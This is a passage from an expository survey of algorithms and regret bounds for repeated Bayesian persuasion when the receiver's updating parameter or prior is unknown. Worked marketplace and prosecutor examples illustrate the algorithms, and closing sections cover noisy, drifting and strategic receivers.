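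Paes Leme and Schneider give a short proof for a slightly different version, in which the step also shrinks when sales alone have narrowed the interval enough. While the step is 1/256, for example, the interval is at most 1/16 long. Each sale raises the lower end by 1/256, so there can be at most 16 sales at this step size. The seller loses at most 1/16 on each sale, for a total of at most 1, and at most 1 more from a refusal, which can happen only once at this step size. The seller therefore loses at most 2 at each step size and uses about log log T step sizes.

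The seller has to search the range again more finely. Mohri and Muñoz Medina examine sellers who make a single sweep, lowering the price until the buyer accepts and then keeping it there. However the seller spaces the prices, the regret over T rounds is at least a quarter of √(T − √T) for some buyer value, or about 25 for 10,000 rounds. Large steps may leave the final price too far below the buyer's value, and small steps lead to too many refusals.

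Pan and colleagues had to change the seller's argument in two ways, neither of which affects the rate. First, a seller gets an answer in every round, but a sender may wait several rounds for an informative signal, so the proof has to include the loss from waiting. Second, the seller's loss from a cautious price is the difference between two prices, but the sender's payoff is a nonlinear function of α, so the proof needs a bound on its slope.

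The method requires that the loss from a cautious choice shrink as the learner closes in on the truth. Paes Leme and Schneider extend the log log T rate to any problem in which the loss is constant on one side of the truth and shrinks like some power of the distance on the other. Feng and colleagues obtain the same rate for a market with one seller and several buyers, where a higher price screens out buyers with low values but too high a price drives every buyer away.

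With three sellers and three buyers, however, they prove that a platform with one price for each side of the market can have regret that grows in proportion to T. Traders who gain little from a deal can take the place of those who gain a lot, and the resulting loss does not shrink as the platform learns more. The log log T rate also depends on the buyers sharing one value. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) reports another result of Kleinberg and Leighton's, that regret grows at least like √T when each buyer's value is a fresh random draw.

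### Why no sender can achieve a slower rate

Pan and colleagues also prove that no sender can improve on log log T regret, by adapting Kleinberg and Leighton's lower bound. They draw ν*, the posterior the receiver needs, uniformly between 0.60 and 1 and show that every sender who follows a fixed plan has an average regret of order log log T over this draw. A sender who randomizes is choosing among fixed plans, so it can't do better on average either. At least one value of ν* must therefore produce regret at least as high as this average.

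The proof counts high signals instead of rounds and divides them into its own phases. Phase k ends when the receiver first rejects a recommendation to take action 1, or after 2^(2^k) − 1 acceptances. Starting from k = 0, these limits are 1, 3, 15, 255 and 65,535. At the start of phase k, the range of possible values of ν* is still at least 0.2 × 2^(−2^k) long with probability at least 1/2.

A lower posterior is riskier because it may not persuade the receiver. If the sender tries a posterior below the midpoint of that range at any time in the phase, there is an even chance that ν* lies above the midpoint, in which case the attempt fails and the sender's expected loss is at least a fixed amount.

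If the sender stays above the midpoint throughout, there is an even chance that ν* lies below it. In that case, the receiver accepts every recommendation, and the phase lasts for all 2^(2^k) − 1 acceptances. During the phase, the sender's posterior is higher than necessary by at least a quarter of the range on average. The number of acceptances is roughly the reciprocal of the range's width, so the losses again add up to at least a fixed amount.

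Either way, every phase has a minimum expected loss, and N high signals are enough to complete about log log N phases. No posterior can exceed 1, so under any scheme worth considering, the sender sends the high signal with probability at least 0.25 in each round. In 10,000 rounds, the sender will almost certainly send at least 1,250 high signals, and the first four phases use at most 274. More generally, over T rounds N is almost certainly at least T/8, and log log (T/8) grows at the same rate as log log T.

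The two bounds grow at the same rate but differ greatly in size. With Pan and colleagues' constants, the lower bound for the small instance at T = 10,000 is only about 0.03, while the regret in the traced game is 5.7. Another algorithm might therefore do several times better than Safe Exploration, although its regret could not grow at a slower rate.

### Does the difference matter in practice?

Pan and colleagues simulate both algorithms on the small instance and report that the results match the predicted rates of log T and log log T. The simulation is weak evidence about typical receivers, because an α of 0.70 is an unusual case for binary search. The fourth midpoint of binary search is exactly 0.70. The receiver breaks ties in the sender's favor, so this probe succeeds and 0.70 becomes the lower end of the interval. Every later midpoint is slightly too high, and all 23 remaining probes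 fail. These failures and that of the first probe bring total regret to about 24.1.

If α were a billionth lower, the fourth probe would fail and all the later ones would succeed. Binary search would then have a regret of about 2.1, less than half that of Safe Exploration. The performance of binary search depends heavily on where α lies relative to the midpoints. If α is equally likely to be anywhere in the starting interval, 13.5 of the 27 probes fail on average.

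An α of 0.71 is close to that average, with 13 failures in 27 probes, so it allows a fairer comparison. The binary search of Pan and colleagues also continues for longer than it needs to. A sender could stop as soon as the interval is no longer than 1/T, as Safe Exploration does, which takes 13 probes for 10,000 rounds and 20 for a million. The expected regret for α = 0.71 is then:

| | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
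|---|---|---|
| Safe Exploration | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Binary search, stopping at 1/T | 6.3 | 10.3 |
| Binary search with 2 × log₂ T probes | 13.1 | 20.1 |
| Full disclosure in every round | 865 | 86,493 |

These figures largely support the objection that log T and log log T hardly differ at any realistic horizon. A sender who knew that α was 0.71 would earn about 3,365 over 10,000 rounds. Safe Exploration loses 0.17 percent of that, binary search loses 0.19 percent if it stops in time, and even the longer binary search loses only 0.39 percent. Full disclosure loses 26 percent, so experimenting at all affects the sender's total payoff far more than choosing the better search does.

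The case for Safe Exploration is stronger if failures matter for reasons the model's payoff leaves out. In the marketplace, a failed probe means that a merchant ignores a fraud warning, and the marketplace may want to limit how often that happens. Safe Exploration has at most five failures in 10,000 rounds, while the longer binary search can have 24 or more. Even the shorter binary search has ten when α is exactly 0.70.

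Safe Exploration can take longer to settle than binary search. In the traced game it needs about 620 rounds, while 27 binary-search probes take about 80. In a game of a million rounds with α = 0.70, the sixth phase of Safe Exploration alone contains about 48,000 safe probes and lasts about 144,000 rounds. These probes reduce the sender's payoff very little, because each is within about a hundred-thousandth of α. But the search is useful only if α stays the same throughout.

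## Choosing probes with many states, many actions or an unknown prior

With two states and two actions, the sender has to find a single cutoff, and a higher α always makes persuasion easier. In larger games, each action has its own region of posteriors, and as α rises some regions grow while others shrink. Pan and colleagues extend Safe Exploration to these games and still achieve regret of order log log T for any fixed game. The problem is harder when the sender also doesn't know the prior, and researchers have only partly solved that case.

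### Regions that move with α

Pan and colleagues give an example with three states and three actions. Their numbers fit the marketplace story if the states are an honest order, a stolen password and a stolen card, and the merchant's actions are to ship the order, run a general check or run a card check.

| | Honest | Stolen password | Stolen card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
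| Merchant's payoff from shipping | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Merchant's payoff from a general check | −2.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Merchant's payoff from a card check | −2.1 | −0.3 | 1.5 |

At the prior, the general check is worth −0.762 to the merchant and the card check −0.786, so the merchant ships by default.

Because the merchant's belief moves only part of the way to the posterior, it prefers action a to action b if

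(advantage of a over b at the posterior) ≥ −((1 − α)/α) × (advantage of a over b at the prior),

where the advantage is the difference in expected payoff. The posteriors that satisfy this inequality for every alternative b form the region of action a. Each inequality gives the region a flat boundary, which is a line with three states and a plane with four. A change in α slides the boundary without tilting it.

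The direction of the slide depends on the prior. At the prior, the general check is 0.762 behind shipping. To make up for this, it must be ahead by 0.51 at the posterior if α is 0.6, but by only 0.19 if α is 0.8. Against the card check, it starts 0.024 ahead, and this lead counts for less as α rises. Stronger updating therefore expands the general check's region where it borders shipping and shrinks it where it borders the card check.

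The interval-safe region of an action contains the posteriors that induce it for every α in the current interval. Each requirement either only rises or only falls as α increases, so the sender only needs to check the ends of the interval. The lower end is stricter for comparisons with actions that are ahead at the prior, and the upper end is stricter for comparisons with actions that are behind. If α lies between 0.75 and 0.85, the general check must beat shipping by at least 0.254, the requirement at 0.75, and can trail the card check by at most 0.004, the requirement at 0.85.

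This region can be empty when the interval is wide, and a sender who used only interval-safe schemes would then have to give up the action. In the example, persuasion is possible if α is at least 0.344. At that value, the general check would need an advantage of 1.45 over shipping, but its payoff never exceeds 0.9. The region can be empty even if the sender could induce the action at each candidate α separately. For every α from 0.557 to 1, some posterior induces the general check, but no single posterior does so at all these values.

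### Threshold tests

General Safe Exploration, Pan and colleagues' algorithm for these larger games, therefore begins with a localization stage that shortens the interval to 1/log T without regard to payoff. This stage repeatedly halves the interval with a test that compares α with a threshold β, using as few signals as possible. Chen and colleagues designed the test to detect people who cling to their prior beliefs, both to understand political polarization and to discount biased opinions in group decisions.

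A linear program finds the best test by choosing how often to recommend each action in each state. It maximizes the total probability of recommending anything other than the default action, subject to two constraints. Every recommendation must be a best choice for a receiver whose α is exactly β, and every non-default recommendation must leave that receiver indifferent between following it and taking the default. If the actual receiver takes the default after a non-default recommendation, α is at most β, and if it does anything else, α is at least β.

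Chen and colleagues prove that no method can beat repeating this scheme, even if it adapts to earlier responses. A signal that falls short of the point of indifference produces the default action on both sides of β, so the response doesn't show which side the parameter is on. A signal that goes past that point is stronger than necessary, so the sender could send a weaker one more often. The test ends with the first signal exactly at the point of indifference, so the sender can do no better than maximize the chance of sending one in each round.

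In some games, one signal is enough to test α. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and the receiver changes its action if its belief falls below 0.3 or rises above 0.7. To test whether α reaches 0.8, the sender can induce posteriors of 0.25 and 0.75 with equal probability and learn the answer from the receiver's response to either one. Chen and colleagues show that a single signal suffices exactly when the prior is a weighted average of posteriors at which a receiver with α = β would be indifferent. If there are no such posteriors, no test exists.

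With two states and two actions, the test for β is also the best scheme for a receiver whose α equals β, so the sender doesn't have to choose between learning about α and maximizing its payoff. In the marketplace example, the two schemes differ, so the marketplace has to choose. Suppose it earns 1 if the merchant runs the general check and 0 otherwise, and the true α is 0.8. The best scheme recommends the general check for every fraudulent order and 17 percent of honest ones, and the marketplace earns 0.584 per round. The test for 0.8 recommends the card check for stolen cards. It produces an informative signal in 64 percent of rounds, compared with 58 percent under the best scheme, but the marketplace earns 0.283 per round.

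The sender can tolerate this because it needs very few tests. In the example, four tests shrink the interval's width below 1/log T, whether T is 10,000 or a million. Pan and colleagues also prove that each round of a test produces an informative signal with at least a constant probability, which depends only on the game and is about 0.2 here. Localization therefore takes on the order of log log T rounds and adds regret of the same order.

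### Nudging a scheme at its corners

The second stage works in phases, like the two-action algorithm. A phase that starts with an interval of length L uses steps of L². For example, if a phase starts with the interval from 0.75 to 0.85, its step is 0.01.

The sender first uses another linear program to compute the best interval-safe scheme. In the example, this scheme recommends the general check for every fraudulent order and 14 percent of honest ones, and earns 0.568 per round. The shortfall from 0.584 is at most proportional to the length of the interval.

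Next, the sender splits each posterior into corners of its interval-safe region, points where several boundaries meet. The posterior for the general check is 12.0 percent honest, 47.5 percent stolen password and 40.5 percent stolen card. The sender replaces it with two signals. The first has a posterior of 12.9 percent honest, 43.2 percent stolen password and 43.9 percent stolen card, and occurs in 52.4 percent of rounds. The second has a posterior of 1.9 percent honest and 98.1 percent stolen password, and occurs in 4.5 percent of rounds. The split preserves the average posterior, and the payoff stays the same because both signals still lead to the general check. After the split, the sender can tell exactly which boundaries each posterior touches.

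A corner is informative if it touches a boundary that moves with α. The sender nudges every informative corner across one such boundary. Both corners in the example touch the boundary with shipping, where the lower end of the interval sets the requirement. To probe 0.76, the sender moves both corners to posteriors at which a merchant with α = 0.76 would be indifferent. This raises the share of honest orders from 12.9 to 13.4 percent at one corner and from 1.9 to 2.5 percent at the other.

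If the merchant runs the general check, α is at least 0.76, and the lower end rises to 0.76. If the merchant ships, α lies between 0.75 and 0.76, and the phase ends. At boundaries where the upper end sets the requirement, the search runs downward. The sender probes 0.84, and if the merchant follows the recommendation, the upper end falls to 0.84.

The nudge creates a problem that doesn't arise with two states. The posteriors now average 50.3 percent honest, while the prior is 50 percent, so no signaling scheme can produce them with the original signal probabilities. The algorithm restores the average by adding a signal, after which the merchant ships, and making the others slightly less likely. In the example, the added signal has a probability of 2.4 percent, and a safe probe earns 0.555. Reweighting the existing signals would earn 0.572, but the algorithm uses a repair that works in every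 game. Pan and colleagues show that the loss from the nudge and the repair is at most proportional to L times the probability of an informative signal.

As with two actions, each phase has at most one failed probe and leaves an interval no longer than L². Once the interval is no longer than 1/T, the sender commits to the best interval-safe scheme for the remaining rounds.

### Enough informative signals, or nothing left to learn

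As with two actions, the sender loses at most a constant over all the safe probes in a phase, provided that the loss from each probe is proportional to L. But a probe lasts until an informative signal arrives. If these signals came once in a thousand rounds, the sender might lose an amount proportional to L in each of those rounds, and the argument would fail.

Pan and colleagues prove that this cannot happen once the interval is short enough. Either informative signals have probability at least some constant, or some scheme with no informative signals is optimal for the true α. That scheme stays away from every boundary that depends on α, so a small error in α does no harm.

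If α is above 0.72, the merchant takes the right action whenever it learns the state. Full disclosure would therefore be optimal for a marketplace that shared the merchant's payoffs, and the marketplace would gain nothing from knowing α more precisely.

The proof starts from a sequence of shrinking intervals around the true α whose best interval-safe schemes send informative signals with probability approaching zero. Only finitely many combinations of boundaries can form a corner, so a finite list of probabilities describes each scheme, and some subsequence of these lists converges. The limit is a valid scheme for the true α and contains no informative signals. It is also optimal, because the shortfall of interval-safe schemes vanishes as the intervals shrink. Informative signals can therefore become arbitrarily rare only if the sender has nothing left to learn.

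When informative signals have a constant probability, the average wait is bounded, so a safe probe adds regret proportional to L. When a scheme without informative signals is optimal, the only loss comes from the nudge. If an informative signal has probability p, that loss is proportional to p × L per round and the average wait is proportional to 1/p, so the probe's regret is again proportional to L. A failed probe adds at most a constant in both cases. Each phase therefore adds at most constant regret, and there are again about log log T phases. Total regret, including localization and the final commitment, is O(log log T).

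### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem requires the receiver to have a unique best action at the prior, so the prior lies strictly inside the default region. As the prior approaches a boundary of that region, the guaranteed chance of an informative test signal falls towards zero and the constant in the regret bound grows.

The theorem also excludes actions that the receiver chooses only when it is exactly indifferent. Pan and colleagues show why with an example in which the receiver takes a certain action only at a belief of exactly 1/2, and the sender earns 1 from that action and 0 from any other. With a prior of 0.25 and an α of 0.70, a sender who knew α would induce a posterior of 0.607 and earn 0.412 per round. A sender who knows only that α lies in some interval, however short, has almost no chance of inducing exactly the required posterior, so its regret would be about 4,118 over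 10,000 rounds and would grow in proportion to T.

The constant in the bound depends on the game and on the true α, and it can be very large. In the marketplace example, the constant that Pan and colleagues derive is at least 2,900. For a game of 10,000 rounds, multiplying it by log log T gives a bound above 10,000, but the marketplace could lose at most 5,842. The bound is therefore uninformative at that horizon, though actual regret may be far lower.

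The bound also applies only when T is large enough for localization to narrow α to a sufficiently short interval. Suppose α is 0.57, so the best scheme earns about 0.50 per round. With T = 10,000, localization ends with the interval from 0.549 to 0.590. No posterior induces the general check for every α in that interval, so the algorithm drops this action. All the remaining schemes earn nothing, and if the linear program returns full disclosure, the algorithm finds no informative signal and commits to full disclosure for the rest of the game. A longer game would leave a shorter interval and avoid the mistake, but the sender can't tell in advance how long is enough.

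In a further extension, the prior and payoffs change from round to round while α stays the same, as might happen when a marketplace sends the same merchant warnings about different kinds of order. The sender observes the prior and payoffs at the start of each round and uses the responses to narrow one interval shared across rounds. Pan and colleagues obtain O(log log T) regret even if the sequence of games follows no pattern, provided that persuasion is possible in every game and the constants have a common bound, which they do if there are only finitely many kinds of game.

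### Learning an unknown prior

Li and Lin study a game in which the sender doesn't know the prior. A new receiver arrives in each round, and each one is a perfect Bayesian who knows the true probabilities of the states. The paper's example is a dating platform that has just entered the Boston market and doesn't yet know how likely a local user is to match well with others, which the user knows from experience.

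The general algorithm compares states two at a time. The sender reserves a signal for two states in which the receiver prefers different actions, so a Bayesian receiver who sees the signal rules out every other state. The sender then varies how often it sends the signal in one state relative to the other until it finds the ratio at which the receiver changes action. The receiver is indifferent at that ratio, so the sender can use it and the receiver's payoffs to calculate the relative probability of the two states.

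In the small instance with two states, suppose the sender always sends the signal in state 1 and sends it with probability q in state 0. If action 1 gains the receiver 2 in state 1 and loses it 3 in state 0, a Bayesian receiver switches actions at q = 2/9. State 1 is therefore 2/9 × 3/2 = 1/3 as likely as state 0, which gives the correct prior of 0.25 on state 1. If the receiver prefers the same action in both states of a pair, the sender compares each with a third state and divides the two likelihood ratios.

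Li and Lin find each switching point by binary search. The sender needs an error of order 1/T, which takes about log T comparisons for each pair. If every state has probability at least p, the reserved signal arrives within 1/p rounds on average. The search therefore lasts on the order of log T rounds, and the sender loses at most a constant amount of payoff in each.

Even a very accurate estimate is unsafe to use directly, because the best scheme for the estimate usually leaves the receiver exactly indifferent. If the sender estimates the prior at 0.250 when it is really 0.249, the scheme with q = 2/9 induces a posterior of 0.5987 instead of 0.60, so the receiver never takes action 1 and the sender earns 0 instead of 0.415. Reducing q to 0.22 would raise the posterior to 0.601 and earn the sender 0.414.

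Li and Lin call this kind of adjustment robustification. They shift each recommendation's posterior slightly towards a belief at which the recommended action is strictly best. They restore the average posterior by occasionally revealing the state, then merge these revealing signals into the ordinary recommendations. The receiver follows the resulting scheme under every prior close to the estimate, and the loss is proportional to the possible error in the estimate. When that error is of order 1/T, robustification adds at most a constant to regret over the whole game, so total regret is O(log T).

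With two actions, the sender can do better without estimating the prior. Li and Lin assume that the sender prefers action 1 in every state and that the receiver takes action 0 at the prior. The sender recommends action 1 in every state where the receiver also prefers it or is indifferent. It then adds the other states in order of the sender's gain per unit of the receiver's loss, as long as the receiver would still follow the recommendation. The probability of a state multiplies both the gain and the loss, so it cancels from the ratio. The sender therefore knows the order in advance and has to learn only how far through it to go.

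This is again a search for a single threshold with unequal losses on its two sides. Li and Lin measure persuasion strength, M, by adding the probabilities of recommending action 1 across all states. In the small instance with a Bayesian receiver, the best M is 1 + 2/9, or about 1.222. The sender starts with M = 2, which fails, and halves it to 1, which works. It then raises M from 1 in shrinking steps, failing at 1.5, succeeding at 1.125 and failing at 1.25, so the best M must lie between 1.125 and 1.25. Regret is O(log log T). For 10,000 rounds of this game, Li and Lin's formulas bound regret at 76 with this algorithm and about 572 with the general one.

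They also prove that, in general, no algorithm can make the sender's total loss grow more slowly than log T. Their hard cases have two states and three actions, and the sender earns a payoff only if the receiver's belief falls in a narrow window around 1/2. The prior could be any of many closely spaced values, each requiring a different scheme. Even a sender who sees every state can estimate the prior only to within about 1/√T, which leaves about 19,000 candidates when T is 10,000. Each response shows only whether the belief was below, inside or above the window. The sender therefore needs on the order of log T rounds to find the right candidate, and loses at least a fixed amount on average in each.

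Li and Lin prove a lower bound of log log T for the two-action case, but only for senders who use two signals. They leave open whether extra signals could help.

The two general results give regret of order log T for an unknown prior and log log T for an unknown α, but they aren't directly comparable, so they don't establish that the prior is harder to learn. Li and Lin's hard cases change with the length of the game, and the window in which the belief must fall narrows as T grows. For T = 10,000, the belief must be within 0.00000025 of 1/2. The bound of Pan and colleagues applies to one fixed game as T grows. A sender who knew the prior but not α would also need about log T rounds to hit a window that narrowed in this way. In the extreme case, the receiver chooses an action only at exact indifference, and the window has no width.

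### When the sender knows neither the prior nor α

With two states and two actions, a sender who knows neither the prior nor α can still achieve O(log log T) regret. Pan and colleagues use schemes that always send the high signal in state 1 and send it with probability m in state 0. The receiver follows the high signal if m is at or below some threshold, so the sender only has to find that threshold. In the small instance, with a prior of 0.25 and an α of 0.70, the threshold is 1/9. A receiver with a prior of 0.30 and an α of 0.607 would have the same threshold and the same best scheme, so the sender doesn't need to know which one it faces.

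The search starts with full disclosure (m = 0), so the first probe succeeds whenever persuasion is possible. The next probe, m = 0.5, fails in the small instance. Pan and colleagues derive a regret bound of 25 for 10,000 rounds of that game, far below the regret from full disclosure in every round.

In larger games, the lower bound of log T still holds, because a Bayesian receiver with an unknown prior is the special case α = 1. Pan and colleagues don't have an algorithm that matches it and leave the general problem open, but they explain why the methods for an unknown prior fail. A signal reserved for two states no longer isolates them, because a receiver with α below 1 still gives some weight to all the other states. With two actions and more than two states, the order in which the sender should add states depends on both α and the prior. Robustification would also have to protect against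 errors in both at once.

Chen and colleagues' method can also test a receiver whose prior differs from the true probabilities of the states, as long as the sender knows that prior. Chen et al. conjecture that testing for bias becomes impossible if receivers have private priors and payoffs, because different types could respond to the same signals in opposite ways.

*Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) considers a Bayesian receiver who has a subjective prior and plays in every round. The sender knows the true probabilities but not the receiver's prior, and the receiver may choose actions to mislead the sender. The paper's algorithms have O(log² T) regret. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) considers a receiver who has two actions and also gets information from a source that the sender can't see. The same signal from the sender can therefore lead to different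 actions in different rounds, so a single response no longer settles a comparison. Regret in this setting is O(T^(3/4)), which grows much faster than O(log² T).

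## When the receiver's response is noisy, changing or strategic

Regret of order log log T requires a receiver who never makes mistakes, keeps the same α throughout the game, thinks only about the current round and updates linearly. Pan and colleagues assume all four conditions and list noisy feedback and other models of updating among their open problems.

### Occasional mistakes

If the receiver never errs, one response settles a comparison for good. Suppose instead that after one high signal in ten, the receiver does the opposite of what it intends. In phase 4 of the traced game, the sender knows that α lies between 0.654 and 0.717 and is about to try the first of 16 evenly spaced values. If α is equally likely to be anywhere in that interval, this first value has a 1/16 chance of being too high. Now the receiver refuses. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the value really was too high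 is

(1/16 × 0.9) / (1/16 × 0.9 + 15/16 × 0.1) = 0.375.

A mistake is still the more likely explanation. After a second refusal at the same value, the probability that the value was too high rises to 84 percent, and after a third it rises to 98 percent. The steps in phase 5 are much finer, so after a single refusal of that phase's first value, there is only a 3.4 percent chance that the value was too high.

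A sender who believed every response would almost certainly be misled, because the traced game contains 201 safe probes and the chance that the receiver refuses none of them by mistake is less than one in a billion. If the receiver refused 0.529 by mistake in phase 3, the sender would never go above that value again and would lose at least 520 over 10,000 rounds. Mistaken acceptances do more damage. If the receiver accepted 0.717 by mistake in phase 2, the sender would never go below that value again, the receiver would follow the sender's recommendations only by mistake, and the loss would exceed 2,600.

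The sender can guard against the receiver's mistakes by repeating each probe until acceptances outnumber refusals by five, or the reverse. This takes 6.25 high signals on average and gives the wrong answer about once in 59,000 comparisons. The search in the traced game then lasts about 3,900 rounds instead of 620. Measured against a sender who knows α and faces the same mistakes, regret rises from 5.7 to about 29, still far below the 750 that full disclosure would lose. But a wrong answer can reduce the total payoff by an amount proportional to T, so the required lead grows like log T. Regret per phase grows at the same rate, and total regret grows like log T × log log T.

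### Responses that change gradually

Repetition works this well only because the error rate stays at 10 percent however close the posterior is to the cutoff. People probably make more mistakes when two actions look almost equally good. Quantal response is a standard model of this, in which the probability of an action rises smoothly with its expected payoff. With two actions, the receiver takes action 1 with probability

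1 / (1 + exp(−λ × advantage)),

where the advantage is the expected gain from action 1 over action 0, and a higher λ means fewer mistakes.

With λ = 10 and the payoffs from the earlier small instance (a gain of 2 or a loss of 3 from action 1), the receiver follows only half of the recommendations at a posterior of 0.75. The sender does best with a posterior of about 0.85, which yields a payoff of 0.286 per round. Aiming for 0.83 or 0.87 instead lowers that payoff by about 0.002. Searching from below has no advantage here, because small errors on either side of the best value reduce the payoff by about the same amount.

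*Rationality-Robust Information Design* (2022) shows that persuading such a receiver is equivalent to persuading a large population of perfectly rational receivers with a particular payoff structure. In the corresponding pricing problem, buyers have different values. If these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a seller who asks p sells with probability 1 − p and earns p × (1 − p) per buyer on average. The best price is 0.50, and asking 0.49 or 0.51 instead loses only 0.0001 per buyer.

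Each error loses the seller little revenue, but the seller learns much less from each response. Half the buyers accept a price of 0.50 and 49 percent accept 0.51, so the seller needs on the order of 10,000 buyers to tell these rates apart. When the seller doesn't know the distribution of values, Kleinberg and Leighton's √T lower bound on regret applies. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* reports that Kleinberg and Leighton also gave an algorithm with regret of order √(T log T), under certain assumptions about how the probability of a sale depends on the price. The constant in this upper bound depends on the distribution.

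A rough calculation explains the square root. Two demand curves can predict the same sales at a price that is best under one of them, so a seller who stays at that price cannot tell which curve is right. Changing the price by x costs about x² per buyer and provides information in proportion to x². A seller who spends a total of I on such experiments can reduce the remaining loss over T buyers to about T/I. The total loss, I + T/I, is smallest when I = √T, where it is about 2√T.

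This lower bound doesn't automatically apply to persuasion. A sender who knows the shape of the response curve and is missing only α has less to learn than a seller who knows nothing about the distribution of values, and might do better than √T.

### Receivers who settle for nearly the best

A sender may have no model of the receiver's mistakes. Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, allow the receiver to take any action whose expected payoff is within η of the best. They ask how much the sender can guarantee itself in a single round if the receiver always chooses whichever of these actions is worst for the sender.

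In the classic scheme for the prosecutor, an incriminating result leaves the judge exactly indifferent, so a judge who tolerates even a small loss may acquit every time. The prosecutor can fix this by incriminating fewer innocent defendants. Suppose the judge gains 1 from a correct verdict and tolerates a loss of up to 0.03. Conviction is better by more than 0.03 whenever the judge's belief in guilt is above 0.515, so the prosecutor can then get convictions in just under 58.3 percent of cases instead of 60.

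Chen and Lin prove that such a margin works in general under two conditions. Each state must have a single best action for the receiver, and each action must be the single best one in some state. Write p for the probability of the least likely state and Δ for the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions in any state. With all payoffs between 0 and 1, the sender can guarantee at least

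(best payoff against a perfect receiver) − η/(p × Δ),

provided that η/(p × Δ) is below 1. The proof robustifies the optimal scheme, much as Li and Lin do when the prior is unknown. The same quantity limits what the sender can gain if the mistakes happen to favour it. For the judge, p = 0.3 and Δ = 1, so the prosecutor's payoff lies between 0.5 and 0.7.

Chen and Lin show with an example why the conditions matter. Two states are equally likely. The receiver earns 1 from action 2 in state 2 and nothing otherwise, while the sender earns 1 only from action 1 in state 1. Full disclosure earns the sender 0.5 if the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour. But action 2 is never worse than action 1 for the receiver, who can therefore always take it, so no signaling scheme guarantees the sender a positive payoff.

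The theorem also covers quantal response, but the guarantee is weak unless mistakes are rare. The prosecutor's guaranteed minimum payoff is about 0.41 when the judge has λ = 100, but it is negative when λ = 10.

A margin also changes what the sender gains from precise learning. Safe Exploration ends with a scheme that leaves the receiver almost exactly indifferent, so even a small tolerance would make every recommendation fail. To allow for a tolerance of 0.05 in the small instance, the sender must raise the posterior from 0.75 to about 0.764. This lowers the sender's payoff by 62 over 10,000 rounds, about ten times the regret from the whole search. The loss grows in proportion to T, so it soon exceeds any difference between log T and log log T regret.

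### A parameter that moves

In the traced game, the sender settles on a scheme after about 620 rounds and keeps it to the end. If α then falls from 0.70 to 0.69, it leaves the narrow interval the sender had correctly placed it in, and the receiver rejects every recommendation. The sender loses about 3,100 over the remaining rounds, almost four times what it would have lost by fully disclosing the state in every round.

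If α rises to 0.71 instead, the sender loses only about 30, but the receiver still accepts every recommendation, so the sender gets no sign of the change.

A fall in α is easier to deal with. If the receiver never makes mistakes, a single refusal proves that α has changed, and the sender can start a new search, losing a few units of payoff. Pan and colleagues' algorithm doesn't include this check. If the receiver occasionally makes mistakes, a refusal is ambiguous again, and the sender has to repeat the scheme to find out whether α has changed.

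To detect a rise in α, the sender has to keep probing above its current estimate. Each failed check at 0.71 loses the sender 0.99, as much as it would lose by missing a rise to 0.71 for about 310 rounds. How often it should check therefore depends on how often α rises and how long each rise lasts, which the sender may not know.

*The Power of Two Choices in Dynamic Pricing* (2026) bounds the regret of a seller whose buyers' values may follow any pattern, under a form of feedback that it finds as good as seeing every value. Regret is of order √(T log³ T) against the best fixed price, and √(S × T log³ T) against a benchmark that uses up to S different prices in succession, so allowing four prices doubles the bound. If the number of changes grows in proportion to T, the bound grows faster than T and is no longer useful. These bounds don't assume that values move slowly, so a sender whose receiver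 drifts gradually might do better.

Evidence suggests that the weight people put on advice isn't constant. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge the direction of moving dots, then revise their answers after seeing those of seven artificial advisers. How much participants relied on each adviser depended on its accuracy and on how well its stated confidence tracked that accuracy. In the first experiment, they had to learn these qualities from feedback after each trial. If receivers respond to a sender in the same way, experimenting with a scheme that produces more false alarms could lower α, the parameter the sender is trying to measure.

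The receiver may also be learning how to respond. Chen and Lin study a receiver that doesn't know the current signaling scheme and chooses actions based on the results of its past ones. They find that the sender can do almost as well as against a receiver that responds perfectly, and in one example the sender does much better.

### Refusing on purpose

A receiver who cares about later rounds can gain by misleading the sender. If a receiver in the small instance with α = 1 responds honestly, it gains almost nothing, because the sender soon settles on a posterior close to 0.60, where action 1 barely breaks even. Full disclosure would give the receiver 0.5 per round, since it could take action 1 exactly when the state is 1.

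To get full disclosure, the receiver has to imitate someone with an α of 0.467, and against Safe Exploration it needs only five refusals:

| Value probed | Posterior | Receiver's sacrifice by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.967 | 0.612 | 0.06 |
| 0.717 | 0.738 | 0.69 |
| 0.529 | 0.911 | 1.56 |
| 0.471 | 0.994 | 1.97 |
| 0.46668 | 0.99998 | 2.00 |

The search ends after about 17 rounds, and the sender settles on full disclosure. The receiver has given up 6.3 in payoff and gains nearly 5,000 over the rest of a 10,000-round game, while the sender loses about 1,670. The receiver needs to refuse only a few times because each refusal eliminates most of the remaining interval, which is also why the search is fast against an honest receiver.

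Sellers have the same problem with regular customers, who can reject a good price in the hope of a better one. In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) consider this problem in online advertising, where the same buyer keeps returning. They measure strategic regret, the revenue a seller loses compared with what a truthful buyer would have paid.

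In *Learning to Design Information*, Li and Lin limit this kind of manipulation by delaying its reward. Their sender, who is trying to learn the receiver's prior, records the receiver's action the first time the relevant signal appears, then keeps the same scheme for m more rounds and ignores the receiver's actions in them. A deceptive action can therefore affect the sender's choices only after the delay. If the receiver values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, deception can gain it at most

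γ^(m+1) / (1 − γ).

For γ = 0.9 and a delay of 50 rounds, this limit is about 0.05. For γ = 0.99, the sender needs a delay of about 760 rounds for the same limit. The receiver may still lie when it is nearly indifferent, because it then loses almost nothing by lying, but such lies cause only small errors in the sender's estimate.

To keep those errors near 1/T, the sender needs a delay of order log T. Binary search needs about log T comparisons, and each now lasts about log T rounds, so regret is of order log² T. The delays also increase the loss from a failed probe, since the sender has to continue with a scheme that isn't working. In the small instance, a delay of 50 rounds would raise the loss for a narrowly failed probe from about 1 to almost 18.

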